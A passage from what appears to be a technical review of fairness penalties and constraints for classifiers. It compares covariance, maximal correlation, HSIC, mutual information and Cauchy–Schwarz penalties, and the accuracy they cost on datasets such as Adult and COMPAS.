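δs₀ ≤ s₁ and δs₁ ≤ s₀,

so δ = 0.8 is a smooth version of the four-fifths rule.

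They solve the problem with sequential quadratic programming. At the current weights θ, the algorithm approximates the loss by a quadratic function and each constraint by its tangent, then finds the change in weights d that solves

minimise gᵀd + ½dᵀHd subject to c(θ) + ∇c(θ)ᵀd ≤ 0.

Here g is the gradient of the loss, H is a matrix that stands in for its curvature, and c(θ) lists the constraint values, which must not be positive. If the ordinary training step satisfies the tangent constraints, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise it tries steps that meet one or two of the constraints exactly. It then recomputes everything at the new weights.

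The experiments used a version of Adult with 32,561 people, and the Law data with 20,798. The model for Adult was a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the model for Law was linear. Both had a sigmoid output and trained for 500 passes over the data. With unscaled surrogates, the smoothed step almost achieved the requested ratio of positive rates, while the sigmoid surrogate fell well short, probably because its input was a probability minus a threshold. With the usual threshold of 0.5, this input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where the sigmoid only ranges from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio s₁/s₀ can then never fall below 0.61, whatever the decisions are. When the input was multiplied by 50, both surrogates closely matched the requested ratio.

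The covariance constraint also reduced disparate impact, but the developer had to find out which value of c produced which ratio. The experiment is weaker evidence against covariance than the theoretical argument suggests, because its models output probabilities rather than the unbounded logits that cause the most trouble.

With δ = 0.8, accuracy on the training data was 81.4% for Adult and 90.1% for Law. The Law figure is only slightly above the 89.1% that approving everybody would give. When Khatti and colleagues added a second constraint, which they call equal impact, accuracy on Adult fell to 75.7%. A model that predicts a low income for everyone gets 75.6%, and its accuracies for men and women separately are almost identical to the network's, so the network had satisfied both constraints by learning almost nothing.

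Khatti and colleagues report that constraints gave more predictable results than penalties and reduced accuracy less. On the Law dataset, a stronger penalty did not always reduce unfairness. The comparison between the two methods is inexact because the penalty acted on the squared difference between the groups' averages, while the constraint acted on their ratio. Training on the Adult dataset took 149 minutes on a laptop with the covariance constraint, 217 with the sigmoid and 380 with the smoothed step. One long constrained run can still take less time than a series of short runs to test different penalty weights.

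### Comparing algorithms for constrained networks

Kliachkin and colleagues (2026) published their benchmark at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It compares four ways of training a network under an explicit bound:

- **The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM)** adds λC + (ρ/2)C² to the loss, where C is the amount by which the model misses its target. It updates λ during training, much as FNNC does.
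- **SSL-ALM** is the same method with an extra term that holds the weights near a slowly moving average of their past values.
- **Stochastic Ghost** solves a small quadratic problem at each step, like sequential quadratic programming, and combines several minibatches of random size.
- **Stochastic Switching Subgradient** takes a step on the loss if the estimated violation is small, and otherwise takes a step on the constraint alone.

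The squared term in the augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) can make the middle of a bulging trade-off curve reachable. In the sketch, if the constraint term is the covariance minus a target of 0.15, with λ = 0.4 and ρ = 5, the objective is 0.516 for models A and C but 0.50 for B, so minimizing it selects B.

The main task was to predict from census data whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The sensitive attribute was race, reduced to white and non-white, and the network did not receive it as an input. The constraint kept the groups' average predictive losses within 0.005 of each other. The table gives averages over ten runs. The published parity figures measure each group's distance from the midpoint, so the table doubles them to show the gap between the groups.

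| Method | Test accuracy | Parity gap, training | Parity gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 79.1% | 0.190 | 0.196 |
| fairret penalty | 78.9% | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| ALM | 75.6% | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| SSL-ALM | 77.7% | 0.148 | 0.166 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 76.1% | 0.164 | 0.172 |
| Switching Subgradient | 78.8% | 0.192 | 0.206 |

Kliachkin and colleagues judge the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. None of the methods came near parity, but the constraint did not ask for it. Switching Subgradient illustrates the difference. It kept the groups' losses closest together, yet its parity gap was no smaller than the unconstrained model's. Its predictions clustered near the middle of the range, which makes everyone's loss similar. (The paper also states that this method favoured the loss over the constraint, but the validation figures show the opposite.)

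In the Virginia task with five marital-status groups, the penalty performed about as well as three constrained algorithms once its weight was tuned. The constraints were easier to tune. Across four settings of SSL-ALM, validation loss stayed between 0.530 and 0.542, and the average excess over the bound was practically zero. Stochastic Ghost was the least reliable because its training was noisy and it had the most settings to choose. On the Oklahoma task, its validation loss ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 depending on those settings.

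SSL-ALM is therefore a reasonable first choice, although in the Oklahoma task the chosen setting only reduced the average excess on validation data from 0.020 to 0.007. No one has proved that any of these algorithms converges on such a problem. Most existing proofs require smooth functions, which excludes networks with ReLU units, and the proof for SSL-ALM covers only linear constraints.

### From training data to new data

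A model can satisfy a bound on its training data and break it on new data. For example, a few extreme scores may equalise the groups in training, and new data may not contain similar scores. In the Oklahoma task, both augmented Lagrangian methods satisfied their constraint in training but deviated from it in one direction on the test set. ALM also did much worse on the test set on a criterion outside the constraint. Among people who received the same decision, the groups' shares of positive labels differed by an average of 11 percentage points in training and 44 on the test set. Khatti and colleagues state that their fairness results hold on test data, but their appendix shows only test accuracy.

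The most extensive evidence of this kind of failure comes from *Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2020), which tested three methods on nine data sets: reweighting the training cases, randomly changing some finished decisions to equalise error rates, and a generalised version of the second method. Each experiment used 100 different splits into training and test data. Results varied widely between splits, and in many splits the treated model was less fair on test data than the original. In four of the nine experiments, no method reached full fairness. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times that in accuracy.

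The models were random forests, and none of the methods was a covariance penalty, so the failure rates do not transfer directly to neural networks. Some failures also had another cause. On Adult, for example, the method for equalising error rates had to meet a different criterion, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the variation with a formula for the variance of a combined objective. The fairness term contributes an amount proportional to

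a² Σ σₛ²/πₛ,

where a is the weight on fairness, πₛ is group s's share of the population and σₛ² is the variance of the relevant outcome within it. For the same variance, a group that makes up 1% of the population contributes 50 times as much as one that makes up half. The formula treats the classifier as fixed, so it describes noise in measuring fairness and leaves out overfitting. It does suggest that a very strong fairness term can be counterproductive, and in 12 of 27 combinations of method and experiment, a partial treatment gave fairer results than a full one.

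A developer should therefore set a tighter bound in training than the model has to meet in use, and check the result on cases not used to choose λ or c, because the best of many validation results is partly luck. With 2,000 such cases per group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the parity gap is 1.6 percentage points. The measured gap then has to be below about 2.4 points for the developer to be 95% confident that the true gap is below 5 points.

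## Penalties that detect non-linear dependence

A model can meet a tight bound on covariance, even on new data, while its scores depend entirely on the sensitive attribute. Suppose z codes age as −1 for young applicants, 0 for middle-aged ones and 1 for old ones, and the three groups are equal in size. If the score is z², the groups score 1, 0 and 1. The mean of z is zero, so the covariance is the average of z × z², or (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the model approves all young and old applicants and no middle-aged ones.

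Covariance can be zero even when the scores depend on the attribute z, because it reflects only the slope of the best straight line through the scores plotted against z. A binary attribute avoids this problem, since a straight line always fits two group means, but covariance still compares only the means of the two score distributions, not their shapes. A more general penalty can detect a curved relationship between the scores and the attribute, compare more of the score distribution, or do both.

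### Maximal correlation

The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) correlation, also known as maximal correlation, is the largest correlation one can reach by transforming both variables:

HGR(z, f) = max over a and b of Corr(a(f), b(z)),

where a and b can be any functions that give a finite, non-zero variance. It lies between 0 and 1, and is zero only if the two variables are independent. In the age example, b(z) = z² gives a correlation of 1. Leaving both variables as they are is also allowed, so HGR is never smaller than the ordinary correlation in absolute value. If the HGR between attribute and score is exactly zero, all groups have the same rate of positive decisions at every threshold.

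For variables with a few categories, HGR can be computed exactly. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, use a theorem from 1975. It starts from a table with one row per decision and one column per group, with entries

P(decision i, group j)/√(P(decision i) P(group j)).

HGR is the table's second-largest singular value; the largest is always 1. In a minibatch, the table's entries come from the network's average class probabilities in each group. Training alternates between finding the best transformation for the current table and taking a gradient step on the network. Baharlouei and colleagues prove that this converges to a point where the objective's gradient is close to zero, provided the objective is smooth enough.

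With a binary decision and a binary attribute, the squared HGR reduces to

Cov(z, σ(f))²/(p(1−p) r(1−r)),

where p is the share of cases with z = 1 and r is the mean predicted probability. This is a squared covariance penalty on the probability, with a normalising factor. A zero value proves only that the groups have equal mean probabilities. In experiments with logistic regression on Adult and Bank, penalties on ordinary correlation usually could not raise the p%-rule beyond a certain level, and the HGR penalty did better. Baharlouei and colleagues attribute this to non-linear dependence. For a single binary attribute, however, the only non-linearity that HGR adds is the sigmoid, so the gain probably comes mostly from replacing the raw score with a bounded output. Their tests with two attributes at once, such as sex and race on Adult, are better evidence for HGR itself.

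### Estimating HGR for a continuous attribute

With continuous variables, the definition fails on any finite sample. If all the scores in a minibatch are different, some function a maps each person's score to that person's age, so the correlation is 1 even if the scores are random. An estimator therefore has to restrict the functions it considers.

Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, use two neural networks as the transformations and train them to maximise the correlation while the main network learns to reduce it. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, object that such flexible functions fit noise and that results vary between runs, so they use polynomials instead, with a default degree of 5. The polynomial HGR is zero exactly when every power of the score, up to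 the chosen degrees, has zero covariance with every power of the attribute, which makes 25 covariances at degree 5. Degree 1 gives the ordinary correlation, and degree 2 is enough to detect the dependence in the age example.

Another version transforms only one variable at a time and takes the larger of the two correlations. Each correlation comes from an ordinary least-squares regression, so this version is almost a hundred times faster than the full one. However, it covers only nine of the 25 covariances, and it fails on points scattered around a circle, where neither variable is a function of the other. On the same data, the neural estimator overestimated the correlation, and its transformations did not generalize to new points from the same distribution.

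Giuliani and Lombardi then trained fully connected networks with the penalty

λ max(0, HGR − τ),

where τ is the highest HGR allowed and λ adjusts itself during training. On the Census data, the networks predicted child poverty, with income as the sensitive attribute and τ = 0.4. On Communities, they predicted violent crime, with the percentage of white residents as the attribute and τ = 0.3. On Adult, the attribute was age and τ was 0.2. The table gives averages over five-fold cross-validation. The score is the share of variance explained for the first two data sets. For Adult, it is the chance of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner.

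| Data set | HGR estimator | Validation score | HGR, training | HGR, validation | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | No penalty | 0.69 | not reported | not reported | 32 |
| Census | Full polynomial | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 70 |
| Census | Fast polynomial | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 38 |
| Census | Neural | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 88 |
| Communities | No penalty | 0.52 | not reported | not reported | 6 |
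| Communities | Full polynomial | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 39 |
| Communities | Fast polynomial | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 12 |
| Communities | Neural | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 60 |
| Adult | No penalty | 0.91 | not reported | not reported | 15 |
| Adult | Full polynomial | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 57 |
| Adult | Fast polynomial | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 22 |
| Adult | Neural | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 73 |

All three penalties met the limit in training, but on Communities none met it on validation data. The unpenalised network explained all the variance in the Communities training data but only 52% in validation, so it was already overfitting badly. The fast version added only 6 or 7 seconds to training and performed about as well as the others. Each row uses its own HGR estimator, so the HGR values don't show which penalty made the networks fairest.

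The study shows that networks can train with these penalties, but not that the penalties are necessary. Giuliani and Lombardi did not compare them with a penalty on ordinary correlation or report the unpenalised networks' HGR. The fall from 0.69 to about 0.20 on Census is large, but any effective penalty would cause a large fall there because the attribute is closely tied to the target.

### The Hilbert–Schmidt criterion

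HGR uses the single pair of transformations that correlate most strongly. *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) proposed the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which instead fixes a list of features for each variable and adds up the squared covariances of all the pairs. In the age example, if the features of age are z and z² and the score's only feature is the score itself, the two covariances are 0 and 0.22, so HSIC is 0² + 0.22² = 0.049.

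Kernels make it possible to use infinitely many features without listing them. For a minibatch of M cases, let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity between the scores of cases i and j, and Lᵢⱼ the similarity between their attributes. Subtracting row and column means from both tables, and adding back the overall mean, gives K̃ and L̃. The estimate is then

HSIC = (1/M²) Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ.

If similarity is simply the product of the two values, this is exactly the squared covariance.

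The kernels determine what a zero HSIC implies. With Gaussian kernels on both variables, where similarity falls off with distance, the population HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. *Fair Kernel Learning (2017)*, an early use of HSIC as a fairness penalty, obtained closed-form solutions for regression. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019) extend that work in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, using a linear kernel (the product of two values) for the score. A zero then implies, at most, that the mean score is the same at every value of the attribute. Li and colleagues point out that predicted incomes could still vary more within one gender, so that the top 10% of predicted earners all had the same gender. Baharlouei and colleagues describe HSIC as measuring only linear dependence, which is true with linear kernels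 but not with Gaussian ones.

For a binary attribute, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on the score equals Google's maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty times a constant that depends on the group sizes. *FairSplit* (October 2026) similarly combines a Gaussian kernel on the network's internal representation of each case with a product kernel on the attribute's categories.

The main difficulty is choosing the bandwidth, the distance at which two values stop counting as similar. With very wide Gaussian kernels, HSIC becomes proportional to the squared covariance, so it no longer detects non-linear dependence. With very narrow ones, each case resembles only itself, so HSIC hardly depends on the scores and the gradient vanishes. Li and colleagues add that if training can adjust the attribute's kernel, it can lower the penalty without making the model fairer. They instead penalise the variance in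 the scores that a function of the attribute can explain. With a sufficiently flexible kernel, this variance does not depend on the kernel's settings.

HSIC also compares every pair of cases, so a batch of 64 needs 4,096 similarities per variable and a batch of 1,024 needs about a million. Like the squared covariance, the HSIC estimate is too high on average when the variables are independent.

### Mutual information

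Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution of decision and attribute is from what independence would give:

I(ŷ, z) = Σ P(ŷ, z) log [P(ŷ, z)/(P(ŷ) P(z))],

summed over all combinations of decision and group. As noted earlier, Kamishima and colleagues based their prejudice remover on this quantity, which is zero only under independence. In a minibatch, the average predicted probability in each group can stand in for that group's rate of positive decisions. A zero estimate then means that the average probabilities are equal, which leaves the usual surrogate gap.

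For two binary variables, mutual information adds little to correlation. For the clerks' decisions in the loan example, mutual information is 0.046 and half the squared correlation is 0.045. These two quantities are always close when the dependence is weak.

Mutual information is more useful when there are several possible decisions or groups, because the sum just gets more terms. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, extends the prejudice remover to combinations of attributes and to models with more than two classes. But five classes and four groups make 20 combinations, so a batch of 64 has only about three people for each. Continuous variables also require an estimate of their joint density. Baharlouei and colleagues object that existing methods minimise an approximation, so even a perfect solution with unlimited data would not guarantee fairness.

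### Cauchy–Schwarz divergence

The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence compares the score distributions of two groups. If their densities are p₁ and p₀, it is

D = −log [(∫p₁p₀)²/(∫p₁² ∫p₀²)].

It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, apply it to predicted probabilities and estimate it from a minibatch as

log(mean similarity within group 1) + log(mean similarity within group 0) − 2 log(mean similarity across the groups).

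The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence uses the same three averages as MMD but takes the logarithm of each. In the earlier example with an MMD of 0.77, the divergence is about 1.3. With a very wide kernel, both measures become proportional to the squared difference in means, so they reduce to a covariance penalty. The amount of computation again grows with the square of the batch size. Liu and colleagues set the bandwidth by a standard rule based on the median distance between cases.

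They argue that the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence gives a tighter bound than its rivals because, for normal distributions, it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference. This argument is not convincing for fairness, because a smaller value is useful only if it still bounds the parity gap from above, and a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence can coexist with a large gap. Suppose half of each group have probabilities tightly clustered around 0.3, and the rest are spread between 0.5 and 1 in one group and between 0 and 0.5 in the other. At a threshold of 0.5, the parity gap is 50 percentage points, but squaring the densities gives the shared cluster so much weight that the exact divergence is close to zero. A wide kernel reduces this problem by blurring the cluster.

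The experiments are more persuasive. Liu and colleagues trained each method on ten splits of each data set and tuned it by cross-validation. The table gives test results for sex on Adult and race on COMPAS. The opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates. Both gaps are in percentage points. The "difference in means" penalty is the covariance penalty on the probability, divided by p(1−p).

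| Penalty | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | Adult: opportunity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity gap | COMPAS: opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 | 67.0% | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Difference in means | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 | 65.0% | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| MMD on hidden layer | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 | 64.4% | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 | 64.5% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
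| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 | 67.2% | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 65.6% | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Liu and colleagues also report results for sex on COMPAS, race on Adult, and both attributes on ACS-I, a newer income data set from US census surveys. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty had the smallest opportunity gap in all six comparisons. Mutual information had the smallest parity gap in four, and Cauchy–Schwarz in the other two. Penalizing the difference in means removed most of the parity gap on Adult and ACS-I but only about half of it on COMPAS. Outcomes in COMPAS are hard to predict, so many predicted probabilities probably lie near the decision threshold, in which case equal group means imply little about decisions.

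The small opportunity gap on Adult is surprising because the penalty ignores the true label. As the FairVIC results showed, parity on Adult usually widens the gap in error rates. A model with near-parity and similar true positive rates must wrongly predict a high income more often for women than for men. The table omits false positive rates, so it would not show this.

The weight on the divergence penalty still needs careful tuning. On Adult, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising it to 0.1 made fairness much worse.

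### A library of fairness terms

*fairret* is a PyTorch library that covers many fairness definitions instead of many measures of dependence. The developer chooses a statistic, such as the rate of positive decisions, and the library compares its value for each group with its overall value. One type of term penalises the relative difference. For demographic parity, this is

|Cov(z, σ(f))|/(mean of z × mean of σ(f)),

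which is another covariance penalty with its own normalising factor. The other type searches for the nearest set of predictions that satisfies the definition and penalises the distance to it. Ten optimisation steps usually give a good enough approximation.

The library accepts continuous attributes, but it checks only for linear influence, so it would miss the disparity in the age example.

In tests on four data sets with networks of three hidden layers, both types of term reduced gaps in positive decision rates and true positive rates with little loss in predictive performance, and the distance-based type did better. Both outperformed HSIC and the prejudice remover, even when compared on only the one attribute those two methods could handle. Terms that are linear in the predictions can therefore compete with richer ones when the attribute is categorical. None of the methods worked well for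 equalising the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the distance-based terms often made that gap worse.

### When plain covariance is enough

For a binary attribute and a yes-or-no decision, all these measures depend only on the group sizes and the two groups' rates of positive decisions. For the clerks' decisions, HGR is 0.30, and the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 0.35 if only identical decisions count as similar. Like the covariance with the decision, each measure is zero exactly when the two rates are equal. If nearly all of a network's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, they are almost yes-or-no decisions, so a covariance penalty on the probability should work about as well as the alternatives. A covariance penalty on the raw logit may not, because the logit is unbounded.

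Small batches are another reason to prefer covariance or ordinary correlation. In a batch of 64 with no true dependence, regressing the attribute on the first five powers of the score raises the average absolute correlation from about 0.10 to about 0.27, because the polynomial has more freedom to fit noise. Giuliani and Lombardi's limit for Adult is lower than that, at 0.2. With a batch of 1,000, the polynomial average falls to about 0.07.

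If the attribute is continuous and the developer suspects a particular curved relationship with the score, penalising a few extra covariances may be enough. In the age example, the score has a covariance of 0.22 with z² and −0.22 with an indicator for being middle-aged. Penalising either would detect the disparity without a kernel or a second network. Indicators for age bands work the same way, but each band needs enough people in the batch for a stable estimate.

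## How much accuracy the penalties cost

In most reported results, covariance penalties and similar penalties reduce accuracy by 0 to 3 percentage points. An accuracy loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the gap between groups remains, because a penalty that changes no decisions also leaves accuracy unchanged. On CelebA, for example, the covariance constraint that Lohaus and colleagues tested did not reduce accuracy, but it left most of the parity gap.

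### What a reported cost measures

The drop in performance is the unconstrained model's score on test data minus the penalised model's. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of correct decisions. Some studies also report the AUC, which does not depend on the decision threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The average log-likelihood, the negative of the logarithmic loss, also reflects how confident the model was in each prediction.

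A penalty can lower accuracy and AUC by different amounts. Liu and colleagues tested a penalty on the difference in mean probabilities. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and AUC by 3.9. On COMPAS, with race as the attribute, it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and AUC by only 0.4. Liu and colleagues report these changes as percentages of the baseline, so the 3.2-point loss on Adult appears as 3.75%.

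The accuracy lost to a penalty has to be measured against a baseline from the same experiment. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) collected accuracies on Adult from earlier papers and found that they differed by up to 17 points, partly because the papers had prepared and split the data differently. Baselines can also vary within a paper. Liu and colleagues' unconstrained network was 85.6% accurate on Adult in the experiments on sex and 84.4% in those on race, although the task was the same. This 1.2-point difference is larger than the 0.8 points by which the penalty lowered accuracy in the experiments on race.

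Studies also measure the remaining gap in different ways. *FairBatch* (2020) uses the largest difference between one group's rate of positive decisions and the overall rate. On Adult, where about two thirds of the people are men, this difference is two thirds of the parity gap, so its value of 0.125 for plain logistic regression corresponds to a parity gap of about 0.19. *FR-Train* (2020) uses the ratio of the two groups' rates.

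### The floor set by base rates

If the groups have different shares of positive labels, known as base rates, parity forces some errors on any classifier. Suppose two thirds of the people belong to a group with 30% positive labels and one third to a group with 10%. A classifier that knows every label must still give both groups the same rate of positive decisions, r. A group with a share b of positive labels then has errors on at least |b − r| of its members, so the overall error rate is at least

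(2/3)|0.30 − r| + (1/3)|0.10 − r|.

Raising r from 0.10 towards 0.30 removes two errors in the larger group for each one it adds in the smaller. The best choice is therefore r = 0.30, which leaves 1/3 × 0.20, or 6.7%, of all decisions wrong. In general, with p the share of cases with z = 1, b₁ and b₀ the two base rates, and g the parity gap that the developer tolerates, the floor is

min(p, 1−p) × (|b₁ − b₀| − g),

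or zero if g exceeds the difference in base rates.

Adult is close to this example. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) reports that women make up 33% of the dataset and that base rates differ by 20 points, so the floor is 6.6%. For race, the smaller group is 10% of the people and the difference is 14 points, so the floor is only 1.4%.

The floor applies to total errors, not to the accuracy a real model loses. A network that is 85% accurate on Adult already makes more than twice as many errors as the floor requires. How much accuracy it loses by satisfying parity depends on which decisions have to change. If the model correctly gives a person a probability q of a positive label, switching that person to the less likely decision lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2q − 1|. This is 0.1 at q = 0.45 and 0.9 at q = 0.05. Parity therefore reduces accuracy only slightly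 if the model is unsure about many people, and reduces it more as predictions improve. For a model that predicts every label correctly, the loss equals the floor.

Equality of opportunity has no such floor, because a classifier that makes no errors has equal error rates across groups. Enforcing it may still lower the accuracy of an imperfect classifier. In *FairBatch*, Zafar and colleagues' constraint for equality of opportunity lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on COMPAS from 68.1% to 65.6%, averaged over ten random seeds. With their constraint for parity, accuracy was 68.4%.

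The penalties can greatly reduce accuracy when one group is harder to classify. Zafar and colleagues generated 10,000 points on which logistic regression was 81% accurate. Its false positive rates were 30% for one group and 7% for the other, and its false negative rates were 26% and 13%, respectively. Constraining the gaps in both rates at once reduced them to 5 and 1 percentage points, but accuracy fell to 58%. The constrained classifier labeled at least 80% of the negative cases in each group as positive. Half of the points had positive labels, so labeling every point positive would have been 50% accurate.

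### Logistic regression on Adult and Bank

Zafar and colleagues averaged their results on real data over five random splits, with 70% of the cases for training and 30% for testing. On Adult, unconstrained logistic regression was 84.6% accurate and predicted a high income for 26% of men and 8% of women. On Bank, it was 91.1% accurate and gave a positive prediction for 25% of the youngest and oldest clients and 6% of the rest. Support vector machines gave almost the same figures.

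The 2019 article reports the accuracy lost to the covariance constraint mainly as curves. The accuracy axis for Adult runs from 79% to 85%, so the constraint lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points, even with the gap close to zero. On Bank the curves stay near 90% to 91%, but always predicting "no" is about 88.5% accurate there, so the unconstrained model could lose only 2.6 points before doing no better than that.

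The 2017 paper compared the constraint with two earlier methods. Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling changes the training data and then fits an ordinary classifier. It performed worst and never reached 80% on the p%-rule. Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover, which uses the sensitive attribute at decision time, did slightly worse than the constraint on Adult and slightly better on Bank.

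The 2019 article added a third method, which trains an ordinary classifier and then gives each group its own threshold. This method had the best trade-off of all, though it also uses the attribute. To compare on equal terms, Zafar and colleagues gave their classifier the attribute as a feature. On Adult, it reached 83.9% accuracy with a gap of 9 points, while separate thresholds reached 84.0% with a gap of 7 points, or 82.8% with a gap of 1 point. On Bank, the constrained classifier reached 90.8% with a gap of 1 point, and separate thresholds reached 90.9% with no gap.

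*FR-Train* later tested the constraint in penalty form, with sex as the attribute. On Adult, accuracy fell from 84.7% with plain logistic regression to 82.6% with the penalty, while the ratio of positive rates rose from 0.33 to 0.83. On COMPAS, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 68.2% and the ratio from 0.47 to 0.78. Predictions on COMPAS are weak, so many decisions can change with little loss of accuracy. The 0.8-point gain is within the usual variation between splits.

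### The price of leaving the attribute out

Zafar and colleagues' experiments on error rates show how much more a penalty can reduce accuracy when the finished model is not allowed to use the attribute. One data set came from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped pedestrians on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The sample had 5,832 people, half of whom were carrying a weapon. The positive decision was not to stop the person.

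Unconstrained logistic regression was 75.1% accurate, with gaps between Black and white pedestrians of 27 points in false positive rates and 12 in false negative rates. With constraints on both gaps and race as a feature, accuracy fell 2.5 points to 72.6%, and both gaps were 7 points. With the same constraints but without race as a feature, the gaps were 5 and 4 points, but accuracy was 64.2%, 10.9 points below the unconstrained model.

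The likely reason is that a model with access to race can adjust the scores of one group directly, which mostly affects people near the threshold. A model without access to race has to change the weights on other features, which also alters many correct decisions that did not contribute to the gap.

On COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues tested the constraints only with race as a feature. Accuracy fell from 66.4% to 65.4%, while the gap in false positive rates fell from 18 points to 2 and the gap in false negative rates from 29 to 3.

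### Benchmarks on neural networks

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 data sets. Three of the penalties in their benchmark are similar to a covariance penalty. DiffDP is the difference-in-means penalty that Liu and colleagues tested. DiffEopp applies it only to cases with a positive label, and DiffEodd applies it to each label separately. The benchmark also includes HSIC, the prejudice remover and two adversarial methods.

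HSIC had the best overall trade-off on tabular data but did less well on images. A larger penalty weight generally produced a smaller gap for every method except ordinary adversarial training, and a smaller gap usually meant lower accuracy. Han and colleagues divide each result by the unconstrained network's and pool the data sets, so their benchmark is useful for ranking methods but doesn't show how many points of accuracy DiffDP loses on, say, Adult.

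Cano Córdoba used the benchmark's code and does report such figures. The networks had three hidden layers and took the sensitive attribute as an input. With the same penalty weight of 1 on every data set, DiffDP gave very different results:

| Data set, attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85% → 83% | 16 → 0.2 |
| Adult, race | 85% → 84% | 11 → 5.4 |
| Bank, age | 91% → 90% | 11 → 3.4 |
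| COMPAS, race | 65% → 65% | 14 → 9.1 |
| German Credit, age | 75% → 72% | 14 → 0.5 |

The penalty did not lower accuracy on COMPAS, but it left most of the parity gap in place, so this result does not show that parity can be reached there without losing accuracy. A larger penalty weight might have closed the gap but lowered accuracy.

Liu and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each data set. Their penalty on the difference in means lowered accuracy by 0 to 3.2 points in six comparisons, and the size of the smaller group helps explain the variation. To reduce the gap between groups by a given amount, a model has to change a fraction of its decisions at least equal to that amount times the smaller group's share of the population. On Adult, this minimum is about 5% of all decisions for sex and 1% for race. Accuracy fell by 3.2 and 0.8 points respectively, roughly in proportion to these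 minimums.

ACS-I, the newer income data set, does not fit this pattern. With sex as the attribute, at least 4.4% of decisions had to change, but accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The changed decisions probably involved scores closer to the threshold. ACS-I's labels are more evenly split than Adult's, which may put more people near the threshold.

An accuracy loss also describes only one point on the curve relating accuracy to the fairness gap, and that curve can be steep. With Liu and colleagues' penalty, the gap on Adult stayed small up to about 82% accuracy, then rose abruptly. The rise began at about 63% on COMPAS and 81% on ACS-I.

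### Variation between splits and seeds

Many reported drops in accuracy are no larger than the variation between runs. Han and colleagues trained unconstrained networks ten times on each data set, with different splits and random starting weights. The table gives the average and standard deviation of their results, next to the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

| Data set, attribute | Accuracy | Same prediction for everyone | Parity gap, points |
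|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.4% ± 0.3 | 75.2% | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.1% ± 1.1 | 54.6% | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| Bank, age | 91.2% ± 0.6 | 88.5% | 10.9 ± 4.3 |
| German Credit, age | 75.2% ± 2.2 | 70.0% | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
| KDD Census, sex | 94.9% ± 0.5 | 93.7% | 3.6 ± 1.6 |

The gap varies much more between runs than accuracy does. On German Credit, the gap can easily differ by 8 points between two runs of the same unconstrained network, so comparing one run with a penalty to one without it tells us almost nothing about the penalty's effect. Agrawal and colleagues had found that the gap also varies more than accuracy with random forests.

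A penalty can make accuracy vary more between splits. On COMPAS with race, the standard deviation of accuracy over Liu and colleagues' ten splits was 1.1 points without a penalty and 3.7 with the penalty on the difference in means. The standard error of the penalised average is about 1.2 points, so the reported drop of 2.0 points could be due to chance. On Adult with sex, the standard deviations were below 0.4 points, so the drop of 3.2 points is well established.

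Results also depend on when training stops. Han and colleagues found that on tabular data and images, fairness fluctuated more than accuracy during training. They reduced the learning rate in steps and stopped when it fell below 0.00001, which made the fairness gaps more stable. A researcher who instead picks the training step with the best test result will underestimate the accuracy lost to the penalty.

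Han and colleagues advise against using Bank, German Credit and KDD Census to test fairness methods, because the original gaps are too small or too variable. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), German Credit is still among the most common choices, along with Adult and COMPAS, for methods that combine group fairness with similar treatment of similar individuals.

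### Two ways accuracy can mislead

Some of Lohaus and colleagues' classifiers reached parity on Adult by giving almost everyone the same prediction. Accuracy can then seem to have dropped only moderately, to about 75%, even though the model is useless.

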